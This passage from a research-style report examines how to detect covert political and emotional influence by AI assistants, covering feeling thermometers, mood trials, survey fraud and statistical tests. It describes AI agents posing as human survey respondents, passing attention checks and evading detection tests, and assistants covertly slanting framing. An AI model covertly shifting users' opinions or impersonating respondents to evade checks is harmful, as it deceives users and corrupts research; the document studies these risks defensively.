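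The main ethical objection to a provider's comparison is that users haven't agreed to take part in research on their political opinions. Providers could reply that they already change their assistants without asking each user, and that comparing two versions they would have been willing to release exposes nobody to an added slant. That may justify assigning versions at random, but not collecting political opinions without permission. Gauthier and colleagues obtained informed consent from 8,363 people before assigning feeds, and a provider could do the same, though the results would come from volunteers, who may differ from other users. The provider could instead assign versions to everyone and ask for consent only when it sends the survey, but some people would then learn about the experiment only after it had begun.

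Privacy is easier to protect because the analysis needs only the version each person used and their survey answers, not their conversations. An independent research group could run the survey and receive a code for each person's version, so the provider never sees an individual's political opinions. The group could also preregister the analysis and have the right to publish whatever it finds, so the provider couldn't release only reassuring results.

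Another objection is that a provider that learns which version moves opinion also learns how to move it, and independent control helps less with this. Publishing the results would let outsiders check whether the provider later adopts the more influential version, but it would also inform anyone else who wanted to build one. The provider could reduce this risk by comparing its current assistant with a single version designed to be more balanced, instead of testing many framings to see which works best.

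## Measuring feelings: thermometers, mood scales and sentiment indices

Studies of newspapers and television have mostly looked for influence in votes and stated opinions. Measures of feeling could pick up changes that those studies miss, such as growing irritation with regulators among people who still support the lending rule. But pollsters and psychologists built most of these measures for other purposes, and some respond to so many things that an AI assistant's influence would not stand out.

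### How researchers score each measure

A feeling thermometer asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, has used it since the 1960s. The party gap is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the opposing party. It is the usual measure of affective polarization, or dislike between supporters of rival parties. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50. For the lending rule, a researcher could ask for ratings of regulators, lenders and people in debt.

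Mood scales measure how people feel in themselves. The best known is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a short questionnaire published in 1988 that measures pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately. It lists ten pleasant states, such as "interested" and "proud", and ten unpleasant ones, such as "upset" and "nervous". People rate each state from 1 to 5, so the total for each set is between 10 and 50. The list doesn't include "calm" or "sad", which makes PANAS a poor choice if an assistant is likely to change those feelings.

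Gallup measures the well-being of whole populations by asking people to picture a ladder running from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They choose the rung they stand on now and the one they expect to reach in five years. Gallup classes people as thriving if they choose at least 7 for now and at least 8 for the future. It also asks about feelings on the previous day, such as worry and enjoyment.

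The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment was built to help forecast spending. Its five questions cover people's own finances, the economy and whether it is a good time to buy large household goods. For each question, the pollsters subtract the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and add 100. If 45% say they are better off than a year ago and 35% say they are worse off, that question scores 110. The pollsters then add up the five scores and rescale the total so that the index equals 100 in early 1966.

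Researchers at the University of Vermont designed the Hedonometer to track happiness in large amounts of public text, such as Twitter posts, without a survey. They paid people to rate about 10,000 common words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). A text's score is the average rating of its words, counting repeated words each time they appear. The researchers usually leave out words rated between 4 and 6, which express little feeling.

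The invented post "Great news, great lender, terrible delay" would score (8 + 8 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 5.25 if "great" had a rating of 8, "terrible" 2 and "delay" 3, and the other two words fell in the neutral band. The score would be the same if the writer meant "great" sarcastically. Such errors matter less over millions of posts, so the method is better for measuring the mood of a country than of a person.

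### Feelings can change when opinions don't

In the burden frame, the regulator is to blame for the delay. Readers with long-held views on income checks may not revise them, but few people have settled how warmly they feel toward regulators. If this reasoning is right, a thermometer could detect framing that a question about the rule would not.

An experiment with an openly partisan chatbot supports the idea that feelings can change separately from positions on issues. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot for up to four exchanges in September 2025. The chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The party gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with participants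 whose chatbot claimed to share their party and agreed with them, the gap ended up 5.3 points smaller when the chatbot claimed to belong to the other party but agreed, and 3.1 points smaller when it claimed to share their party but disagreed. Participants' positions on the issue did not detectably change.

Researchers need to report people's ratings of their own party and the other party separately, because the gap between them can shrink when people become fonder of their opponents or less attached to their own side. Agreeing opponents mainly made people warmer toward the other party, by 4.3 points, while disagreeing allies mainly made people colder toward their own, by 2.3 points.

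The experiment is weaker evidence about covert influence because the chatbot announced its party. Participants also chose issues they cared about, and opinions on such issues are hard to shift in a few minutes. The changes in warmth had disappeared when Kim and colleagues surveyed 82% of the participants again at least four weeks later.

### Reordering hostile posts on X

The feed-reordering experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025, comes closer to covert influence. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes a ten-day study during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants saw their usual feeds for three days. For the next seven, a browser extension reordered the feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as animosity toward the other party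 and opposition to bipartisanship, and the researchers treated posts with at least four of these features as hostile.

In one experiment the extension pushed hostile posts further down. In a parallel one, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
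|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, during the week | 3.2 points warmer | 2.6 points colder |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | 2.1 points warmer | 2.5 points colder |
| Anger, during the week | 5.1 points lower | 5.1 points higher |
| Sadness, during the week | 3.7 points lower | 4.4 points higher |
| Anger and sadness, after the study | No detectable change | No detectable change |

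The first four rows use 100-point scales. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the study with about three years of rising hostility between the US parties. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the comparison shows the size of the change but not how long it lasts.

These experiments could easily have missed the effect. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, which implies a standard error of about 1 point and a smallest detectable effect of about 2.8 points. If the true effect were 2.1 points, the study would have detected it only slightly more than half the time. The same is true of the group with more hostile posts. The published effects may therefore be somewhat too large, but two separate samples moved in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted, so chance is a less likely explanation.

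The timing of the questions also affected the results. Effects on anger and sadness appeared when the researchers asked short questions inside the feed, but not when they asked people afterwards which emotions they had felt on social media over the previous week. An assistant could similarly irritate someone for ten minutes at a time without the irritation showing up in a weekly survey.

Most participants (74.2%) said the extension made no difference to their experience of X. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that users could not notice the reordering. A feeling thermometer can therefore detect an influence that people don't report when asked. But the posts were openly hostile, and only their selection was hidden. A calm answer about loan paperwork is likely to change feelings less.

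### Learning to see sadness

Working with a biased AI can also change how people judge feelings in others. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on earlier participants' answers, 53% of which were "more sad". The system amplified this bias, classifying 65% of sets as more sad.

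New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. They had called 49.9% of sets sad before working with the AI, and called 56.3% sad in their initial answers while working with it, rising to 61.4% in the last block. Because they gave those initial answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same set, they had learned the bias and were not just copying. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased.

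According to Glickman and Sharot, participants often did not realize how much the AI influenced them. However, they openly saw the AI's verdict hundreds of times in a row, which is far more concentrated than a slant spread over months of ordinary conversation. The experiment also measured how people perceived sadness, not how sad they were. A researcher could adapt the method to the lending rule by asking people to judge how worried or trustworthy borrowers look in photographs. People may find it harder to guess the purpose of that task than of a direct question about lending.

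### Facebook and very small effects on mood

Detecting small effects of what people read on their feelings takes very large samples. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in January 2012. The researchers hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Each group had a matching control group, for which they hid a similar proportion of posts at random. They then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts.

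Users who saw fewer positive posts reduced their share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, and users who saw fewer negative posts reduced their share of negative words by 0.07 points. The larger change amounts to one fewer positive word per thousand, or one in every 25 posts, since posts in the study averaged about 40 words. Both effects were about 0.02 SD. By the rule of thumb for sample size, detecting an effect that small takes about 39,000 people per group, and the study had about 155,000 per group.

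People who saw fewer positive posts also used slightly more negative words. The paper reports this effect as 0.001 SD, but its test statistic implies about 0.01. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation alone can't explain the effect, since these users had not seen extra negative posts to copy. But the study inferred moods from words, and people may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse.

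The experiment shows what a provider could detect, but a provider might also have to justify how it collected the data. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

### Randomised trials of chatbots and mood

Trials of chatbots and mood show how much ordinary use changes people's feelings and what is needed to attribute a change to the chatbot, but they have not tested political framing.

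Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to a personal topic, an impersonal topic or a free choice. Across the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. But there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Heavier users were lonelier at the end, but this may be because lonely people talk to a chatbot more. Only the differences between randomly assigned groups can be attributed to the type of conversation, and those were small.

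Later trials had clearer comparisons. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant, and had people talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. The comparison group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) played word games instead of chatting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises that study's results.

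| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, 28 days | Personal topics against a free choice | Slightly lonelier, by well under 0.1 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, 4 weeks | Friendlier against more distant versions | Mood after chats 2.5 points higher out of 100; no change in emotional health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days against 1 day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower; no significant change in emotional state |
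| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183, 21 days | Companion chatbot against word games | No overall effect on loneliness |

These null results differ greatly in how much they rule out. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect on emotional health, a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being, at 0.00 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. The companion-chatbot trial had about 90 people per group if the groups were equal, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.4 SD without adjusting for earlier answers. It therefore provides little evidence about smaller effects.

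Mood measured right after a conversation can mislead in the other direction. The friendlier model's advantage in mood shrank by about 1.5 points over 20 sessions. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a small field study of stress-management chatbots, people felt calmer and more positive after talking to either of two chatbots. Their heart rates were also about four beats per minute lower during conversations than in the hours before and after. But mood improved by a similar amount with both chatbots, and sitting down to reflect for a few minutes without a chatbot might have had the same effect. A before-and-after change in mood therefore can't show whether a system caused it, or which one.

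In Zhao and colleagues' randomized trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness, and the effect remained two weeks after the trial among the 442 people who answered again. But many participants had started asking friends or colleagues for help, or spent more time with other people, so the change may have had nothing to do with what the assistant's answers said. A trial of framing has to keep the amount of chatbot use the same in every group and vary only the emphasis, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the time spent.

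Averaging the items on a mood scale can hide a change in one feeling, but testing each component separately makes false positives more likely. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being chatbot, found no effect on overall positive feeling, but found effects of about 0.04 SD on two of its components, calm and well-being (*p* = 0.013 and 0.025). The full scale has six components. If the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all six and the three negative ones showed no effect, neither result would count as significant.

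A general scale can also miss a specific change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the OpenAI and MIT trial to see whom people preferred to talk to about personal matters. Daily conversations shifted their preference from people toward AI, but only in the group that discussed personal topics. Measuring only loneliness would have missed this shift.

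Longer studies exist, but they lack random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who stayed closely engaged with the chatbots reported lower well-being. Unhappiness could have led them to the chatbots, or something else could have caused both, so the study can suggest that the chatbots lowered well-being but can't establish it.

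### Where the measures mislead

Druckman and Levendusky (2019), in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?*, found that when people rate "the other party", they think more of politicians than of ordinary voters, and they feel colder toward politicians. A fall in warmth toward a party may therefore reflect a scandal in Congress rather than worse relations between neighbours. Piccardi and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about "people" of the opposing party. In a study of the lending rule, a thermometer for "the government" would combine feelings about the regulator's staff and the president, so the researcher should ask about each by name.

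Consumer sentiment depends heavily on who holds power. After the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, supporters of the winning party became more optimistic about the economy and supporters of the losing party more pessimistic, before any new policy could have had much effect. These shifts can be mistaken for AI influence when an assistant's users and non-users differ politically. Suppose an election raises sentiment by 20 points among the winner's supporters and lowers it by 20 among the loser's. If 60% of users and 50% of non-users backed the loser, average sentiment falls by 4 points among users and stays the same among non-users. In a difference-in-differences study, this 4-point drop would look like an effect of the assistant.

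Weather, seasons, news and prices also change people's mood. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was not raining. A researcher who compared a rainy region that had the assistant with a dry region that didn't could mistake the rain's effect on mood for the assistant's influence. Some of the rain's effect would also spread to the dry region through friends' posts.

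Indices based on public text also describe only the people who write. In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words in total. If cheerful people stop posting during a long argument about lending, the average post will become gloomier even though nobody's mood has changed.

AI-written text makes sentiment indices even less reliable as measures of mood. Suppose posts that people write alone average 5.8 on the Hedonometer's scale, and posts they polish with an assistant average 6.1 because the assistant adds pleasant words. If the polished share grows from 10% to 40%, the average rises by 0.09 points (0.3 × 0.3) even if nobody is happier. For comparison, Christmas stands out from an ordinary day by only a few tenths of a point. The rise would be a real effect of AI on public text, but it would look like a change in public mood.

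Word counts can also miss a frame or get its direction wrong. "Lenders will need two more documents for every loan" and "Lenders will check that every borrower can afford to repay" present opposite sides of the rule, but neither contains a strongly happy or sad word. A longer answer that presents the rule as a safeguard might describe debt, eviction and bankruptcy, and so score as sadder than one that presents it as a burden, even though it favours the rule. CITP's audit found that personalised answers differed in slant without differing much in tone. Someone who monitored only the emotional tone of an assistant's answers could mistake a strong frame for a neutral one.

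### Detecting influence and attributing it

A measure can detect influence if it changes enough when people's feelings change. Whether researchers can attribute that change to an AI assistant depends mostly on the study design, so the same feeling thermometer can be sufficient in an experiment but not in a national poll.

| Measure | Can it detect an assistant's influence? | Can it attribute the influence? |
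|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer | Yes, if the shift is about 3 points and each group has several hundred people who also gave earlier ratings | Yes with random assignment; otherwise only with a good natural experiment |
| Mood scale | Yes, for brief changes during or just after use; lasting changes seem very small | Yes with random assignment and equal chatbot use in every group |
| Gallup's well-being surveys | Only a large change across much of the population | No |
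| Consumer sentiment | Only a large change in views of the economy | No; elections and prices have stronger effects |
| Word-based sentiment | Yes, for changes in wording across very large groups; not reliably for feelings or frames | Only if a platform randomly changes what people see |

The national indices fail to detect AI influence on feelings, let alone identify AI as the cause. If using an assistant lowered well-being by 0.05 SD among the 40% of people who used it, the national average would fall by 0.02 SD, an effect as small as those in the Facebook experiment. Even a survey large enough to detect that drop could not distinguish it from the effect of a bad winter.

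The thermometer is the most useful of the five for studying covert influence, because respondents can use it to rate the groups a frame blames. It also costs little to add to a survey experiment or a panel. For the lending rule, warmth toward regulators is the obvious main outcome to preregister.

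## When survey answers stop measuring opinion

A feeling thermometer, like any survey question, is useful only if a person answers it, gives their own answer, and understands the question as the researcher does. *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* (Aung, 2026) calls it a fundamental assumption of survey research that answers reflect what respondents themselves know, believe and do. AI can undermine that assumption in several ways, and the resulting errors can look like covert influence or hide it.

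### Respondents who aren't people

Pollsters have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a particular line, to catch careless people and simple software. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave an AI respondent 20 standard checks, 300 times each, and it passed 99.8% of the time. Its other answers fitted the age, income and education of the person it was imitating, so it would not have stood out in the data.

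A few false answers can change the result of a close poll. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 answers for one candidate would have reversed the lead, and adding 55 to 97 would have put the new lead outside the margin of error. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600, every 16 answers added for one side change the gap by about a point. A change in support for the lending rule would be harder to fake. If 1,000 real respondents were evenly split, it would take 144 false answers, or one in eight of the enlarged sample, to lower support by 6.3 points, the smallest change that two polls of 1,000 can reliably detect.

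Random assignment gives survey experiments some protection from AI respondents by spreading them evenly across the arms. If they ignore the text, they only dilute its effect, as prior exposure does. If they make up 20% of the sample, a true effect of 0.14 SD would appear as 0.11 SD. The greater danger is that they answer the way the researcher expects people to. When Westwood repeated a published experiment on support for military strikes, the AI respondent correctly guessed the study's purpose in 85% of trials in one condition and 96% in the other. A framing experiment could therefore find the expected effect among respondents who have no opinions.

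Researchers disagree about how common such respondents are. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first gave 12 AI-detection tests to 211 people in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, whereas commercial AI agents with simple instructions always failed at least one.

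Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which has since stopped accepting new customers. The Prolific rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. The higher rates can include people as well as AI agents, since a person who looks up answers or pastes in text can also fail.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint covering 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, estimated the prevalence of AI agents at 11% to 16% on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. The responses it flagged looked more like the work of older survey bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders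 can't check the tool. The independent estimates from Zhang and colleagues are therefore the better guide, but MTurk did worst by a wide margin in both studies.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing a survey when given the link is much easier than maintaining an account on a panel that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. Westwood demonstrated only the easier task. One coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

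People who answer carelessly for money may be a larger problem than AI-written answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 11,114 people who had signed up for online polls. In that survey, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many more than honest answers would produce. Coders judged only 1% of answers to an open-ended question to be probably AI-written, but they could catch only obvious cases, and the fieldwork was in November 2024.

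Careless survey answers can look like an assistant's influence. Suppose 7% of a sample say yes to every question. Among the rest, who answer honestly, 40% use an assistant, and half of users and half of non-users support the lending rule. The survey would then show 58% support among users and 50% among non-users. A researcher might attribute the 8-point gap to the assistant, though it comes entirely from the people who said yes to everything.

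Pollsters who recruit by address reply that their samples are largely safe. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, explains that nobody can sign up for its panel. Pew chooses home addresses at random and invites people by post. Panelists take fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so one who cheated with AI would earn at most about $22 a month. In Kennedy's example, someone running fake accounts on open platforms could earn $30,000. Westwood also thinks samples recruited by address or by random telephone dialling are probably immune. For face-to-face surveys such as the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) calls the concern "virtually nonexistent".

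These replies answer the worry about mass fraud. Kennedy concedes that a genuine panelist could still ask a chatbot for help with an answer.

### Answers written with an assistant

Estimates of how many respondents get AI help vary because they measure different things. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which roughly a third said they had used AI for open-ended questions, most often to help express their thoughts. In a pilot study for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of respondents reported no AI use in their Prolific work, and the rest reported using it only for minor language revisions.

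Measures of behaviour give different figures. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. That is an upper limit on AI use, since people copy text for many reasons. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a stricter standard that combined repeated pasting with people's own reports. In five-minute surveys in the summer of 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. None of their 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, although the researchers had flagged five of them, so self-reports probably understate its use.

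The answers that Xu and Malkin flagged were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12) and mentioned more themes (four against one). They were also more alike, averaging 0.54 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 means identical, compared with 0.35 for the rest. Asked how drone operators should handle people's data, about 30% of unflagged participants wanted it deleted, compared with 11% of flagged participants.

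Of the 46 flagged participants, 41 came from MTurk, while most of the other participants came from Prolific, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with differences between the platforms. The study that Zulkey describes avoids this problem by comparing AI-written text with answers that people gave before ChatGPT's release. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. But the AI text in that study was written entirely by AI, and people who only ask a chatbot to fix their grammar may still express their anger in their answers.

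If AI does smooth out people's wording, a researcher reading open-ended answers about regulators could wrongly conclude that people were less irritated, when they had only started using AI to write their answers. Opinions would seem to converge most among men, Black respondents, Republicans and college graduates, who were more likely to report using AI.

Studies of AI influence face a further difficulty because respondents may use the AI system under study to write their answers. Suppose 20% of people would mention costs when describing the lending rule in their own words, while an assistant mentions costs in 60% of the answers it writes. If 30% of respondents let the assistant write their answer, the share mentioning costs becomes 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. Surveys of 1,000 people before and after the assistant became popular would easily detect that 12-point rise, which would look exactly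 like the spread of the burden frame even if nobody's opinion had changed. If the researcher used the same model to classify the answers, its classifications might also be biased towards the frame it had written.

Influence can also go undetected in an experiment if people in the comparison group consult the assistant while answering, which narrows the gap between the groups.

Deleting suspicious answers also introduces error. Rilla and colleagues point to evidence that exposure to AI-suggested wording changes how people write afterwards, even when they write without AI. Someone who has absorbed an assistant's language may therefore sound like one, so a researcher who removes every answer that sounds like AI may be removing the people the assistant influenced most.

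### Words that change their meaning

Even when people answer unaided, an assistant may have changed what the question means to them. Suppose a survey asks how fair the lending rule is to borrowers, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). Someone who has read for months about the burden of paperwork may come to call a process fair only if it involves almost no paperwork. Their rating of the rule then falls, even though their expectations of how it will treat borrowers haven't changed. If an assistant calls every new regulation "extreme", people may also start to agree that the lending rule is extreme when they mean only that it is new.

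In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes to account for differences in how people use a survey scale. Respondents rate the survey's subject and a few short, fixed descriptions of fictional cases on the same scale. Because the descriptions never change, if people start rating them differently, this suggests that their use of the scale has changed.

For the lending rule, one case might be Ana, whose lender asks for one payslip and approves her loan the same day. Another might be Ben, whose lender demands six months of bank statements and takes three weeks to decide. The table gives one person's invented fairness ratings, with two possible outcomes after a year of using an assistant.

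| | Ana's case | The lending rule | Ben's case | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4 | 2 | Between the two cases |
| After, if only the scale has shifted | 4 | 3 | 1 | Between the two cases |
| After, if a change of view is hidden | 5 | 4 | 4 | Level with Ben's case |

In the second row, the rule's rating has dropped by a point, so an ordinary survey would show a loss of support. But the ratings of both cases have dropped as well, and the person still considers the rule fairer than Ben's treatment and less fair than Ana's. In the third row, the rule's rating hasn't changed, so an ordinary survey would show no change in opinion. But the person now uses "fair" more loosely and thinks the rule is no better than the treatment they once rated 2.

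To correct the answers, the researcher replaces each rating of the rule with its position relative to the ratings of the cases. With two cases there are five positions: below Ben's rating, level with it, between Ben's and Ana's, level with Ana's, or above Ana's. The researcher then compares these positions between users and non-users, or between the arms of an experiment. More cases give finer positions but make the survey longer.

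Correcting survey answers with vignettes can reverse a result. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in their government. The Chinese respondents rated themselves higher, but relative to the vignettes, the Mexican respondents had more say.

The method assumes that each person uses the scale in the same way for the cases as for the rule, and that everyone understands the cases alike. An assistant could break the second assumption. If it leads its users to imagine Ana's payslip as an intrusion into her privacy, they are judging a different situation from other people, and the correction would remove part of the influence the study is trying to measure.

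A change in what people call fair may also matter in itself, because politicians and campaigners use words like "fair" in their arguments. Researchers should therefore report the raw ratings, the corrected positions and the ratings of the cases separately.

### Safeguards in order of cost

Rewording questions takes very little effort. Answers to "Should a lender have to see a payslip before granting a loan?" depend less on anyone's idea of fairness than answers to "Is the rule fair?" If the rating questions come before any open-ended ones, a respondent who turns to an AI assistant for help with the writing will already have given their ratings. This order doesn't help if they consult the assistant from the start.

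Asking people not to use AI is just as easy. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked, compared with four of the 50 they hadn't, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.12). Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of participants used AI despite being asked not to. In a study of AI influence, the request may also reveal what the study is about.

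Vignettes add a minute or two to a survey. They can reveal shifts in how people use a scale, but they can't show whether a human gave the answers.

Screening respondents with trap questions, such as whether they have visited the International Space Station, reduced the share of habitual yes-sayers in Mercer's study from 7% to 1%. Matching names to voter records raised the share to 12% because it removed many genuine respondents who preferred not to identify themselves. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* (2026) found that comparing respondents' stated age with their birth year caught only one in five fraudulent records.

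Text detectors are also a weak defence against AI that imitates a whole respondent. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that such imitation pushed the detectors' accuracy toward chance, and that clues in how the respondent behaved worked better. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that typing patterns were the most effective single test. Blocking copy and paste is less effective. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants on MTurk may have used AI despite such a block, and 29.4% gave answers that were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no".

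Even careful screening can fail when an AI agent's designer knows the tests. One such agent evaded every test used by Zhang and colleagues that it attempted, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. That would deter people who fill in surveys for money, but not necessarily someone who wanted to change a poll's result.

Recruiting panelists by address costs even more. It removes most of the incentive for fraud, but panelists can still ask an AI assistant for help at home.

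In-person interviews are the most expensive safeguard, but a small sample can be used to check a larger online one. With 200 interviews and 1,000 online answers, the researcher can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points on an evenly split question. An interviewer can confirm that a person is answering without help, but not that "fair" still means to that person what it meant a year ago, so the interviews should include the vignettes too.

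## Judging a positive or a null result

Most people who want to know whether an assistant influences its users will rely on other people's studies. How much they should believe a positive or null result depends on how plausible the effect was before the study and how likely the study was to detect it if it existed.

### What a null result is worth

Suppose 1,000 studies each test whether an assistant shifts opinion on some issue, and in 200 of them it does. The prior probability, meaning the chance that an effect exists before anyone sees the results, is 20%. With the usual 5% significance test, 40 of the 800 studies without a real effect produce a false positive, and the other 760 correctly find no effect. The number of real effects detected, out of 200, depends on the studies' power.

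| Power | Real effects found | Real effects missed | Chance of a real effect after a positive result | Chance of a real effect after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 20 / (20 + 40) = 33% | 180 / (180 + 760) = 19% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 180 / (180 + 40) = 82% | 20 / (20 + 760) = 3% |

A null result from a study with 10% power lowers the probability that the effect is real from 20% to 19%, so it provides almost no evidence. A null result from a study with 90% power lowers it to about 3%. A positive result from the 10%-power study is also weak evidence, because false positives outnumber true positives by two to one.

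Published reports often omit the statistical power, but a reader can work it out from the sample size. An experiment with 100 people per group has about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, the size that Shu and colleagues found for a default AI summary. A null result from that experiment would leave the probability of an effect at about 18%.

The prior is a judgement, and an audit can inform it. If an audit finds that an assistant's answers about the lending rule dwell on costs, a prior of 50% might be reasonable. A null result would then lower the probability of influence to about 10% if the study had 90% power, but only to 49% if it had 10% power.

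### Testing for the absence of an effect

Researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because their result was not significant, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls a mistake. In an equivalence test, the researcher instead chooses the smallest effect that would matter, assumes the true effect is at least that large, and checks whether the data contradict this assumption. Lakens (2016) gives the example of medical researchers who test whether a cheaper drug is no worse than the existing one.

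The simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) and checks that it lies entirely between the two limits. They have to set the limits beforehand, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick limits just outside it.

Kalla's eight-week experiment estimated the effect of stealth persuasion at 0.034 SD. If the standard error was 0.026 SD, the 90% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.08 SD, which rules out an effect of 0.10 SD (5 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question) but not one of 0.05 SD. If it was 0.044 SD, the interval includes 0.10 SD too.

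Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. If the true effect is zero, a study has an 80% chance of ruling out effects as large as Δ with:

people needed per group ≈ 17.1 / Δ²

The study needs about 1,700 people per group when Δ is 0.10 SD and 42,800 when Δ is 0.02 SD. If the true effect is half of Δ, it needs about three times as many.

Very large studies can find effects that are real but trivial. A provider comparing two versions of an assistant across a million users might estimate an effect of 0.01 SD, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.015. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend combining the ordinary significance test with a three-sided test, which checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter. In this case, the two tests together would show that the effect exists but is negligible.

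### How large an effect has to be to matter

The smallest effect that matters depends on the decision at stake. One voter in a hundred switching candidates can reverse an election decided by less than 2 points, but a drop in support for a settled policy from 80% to 79% is unlikely to change any legislator's vote.

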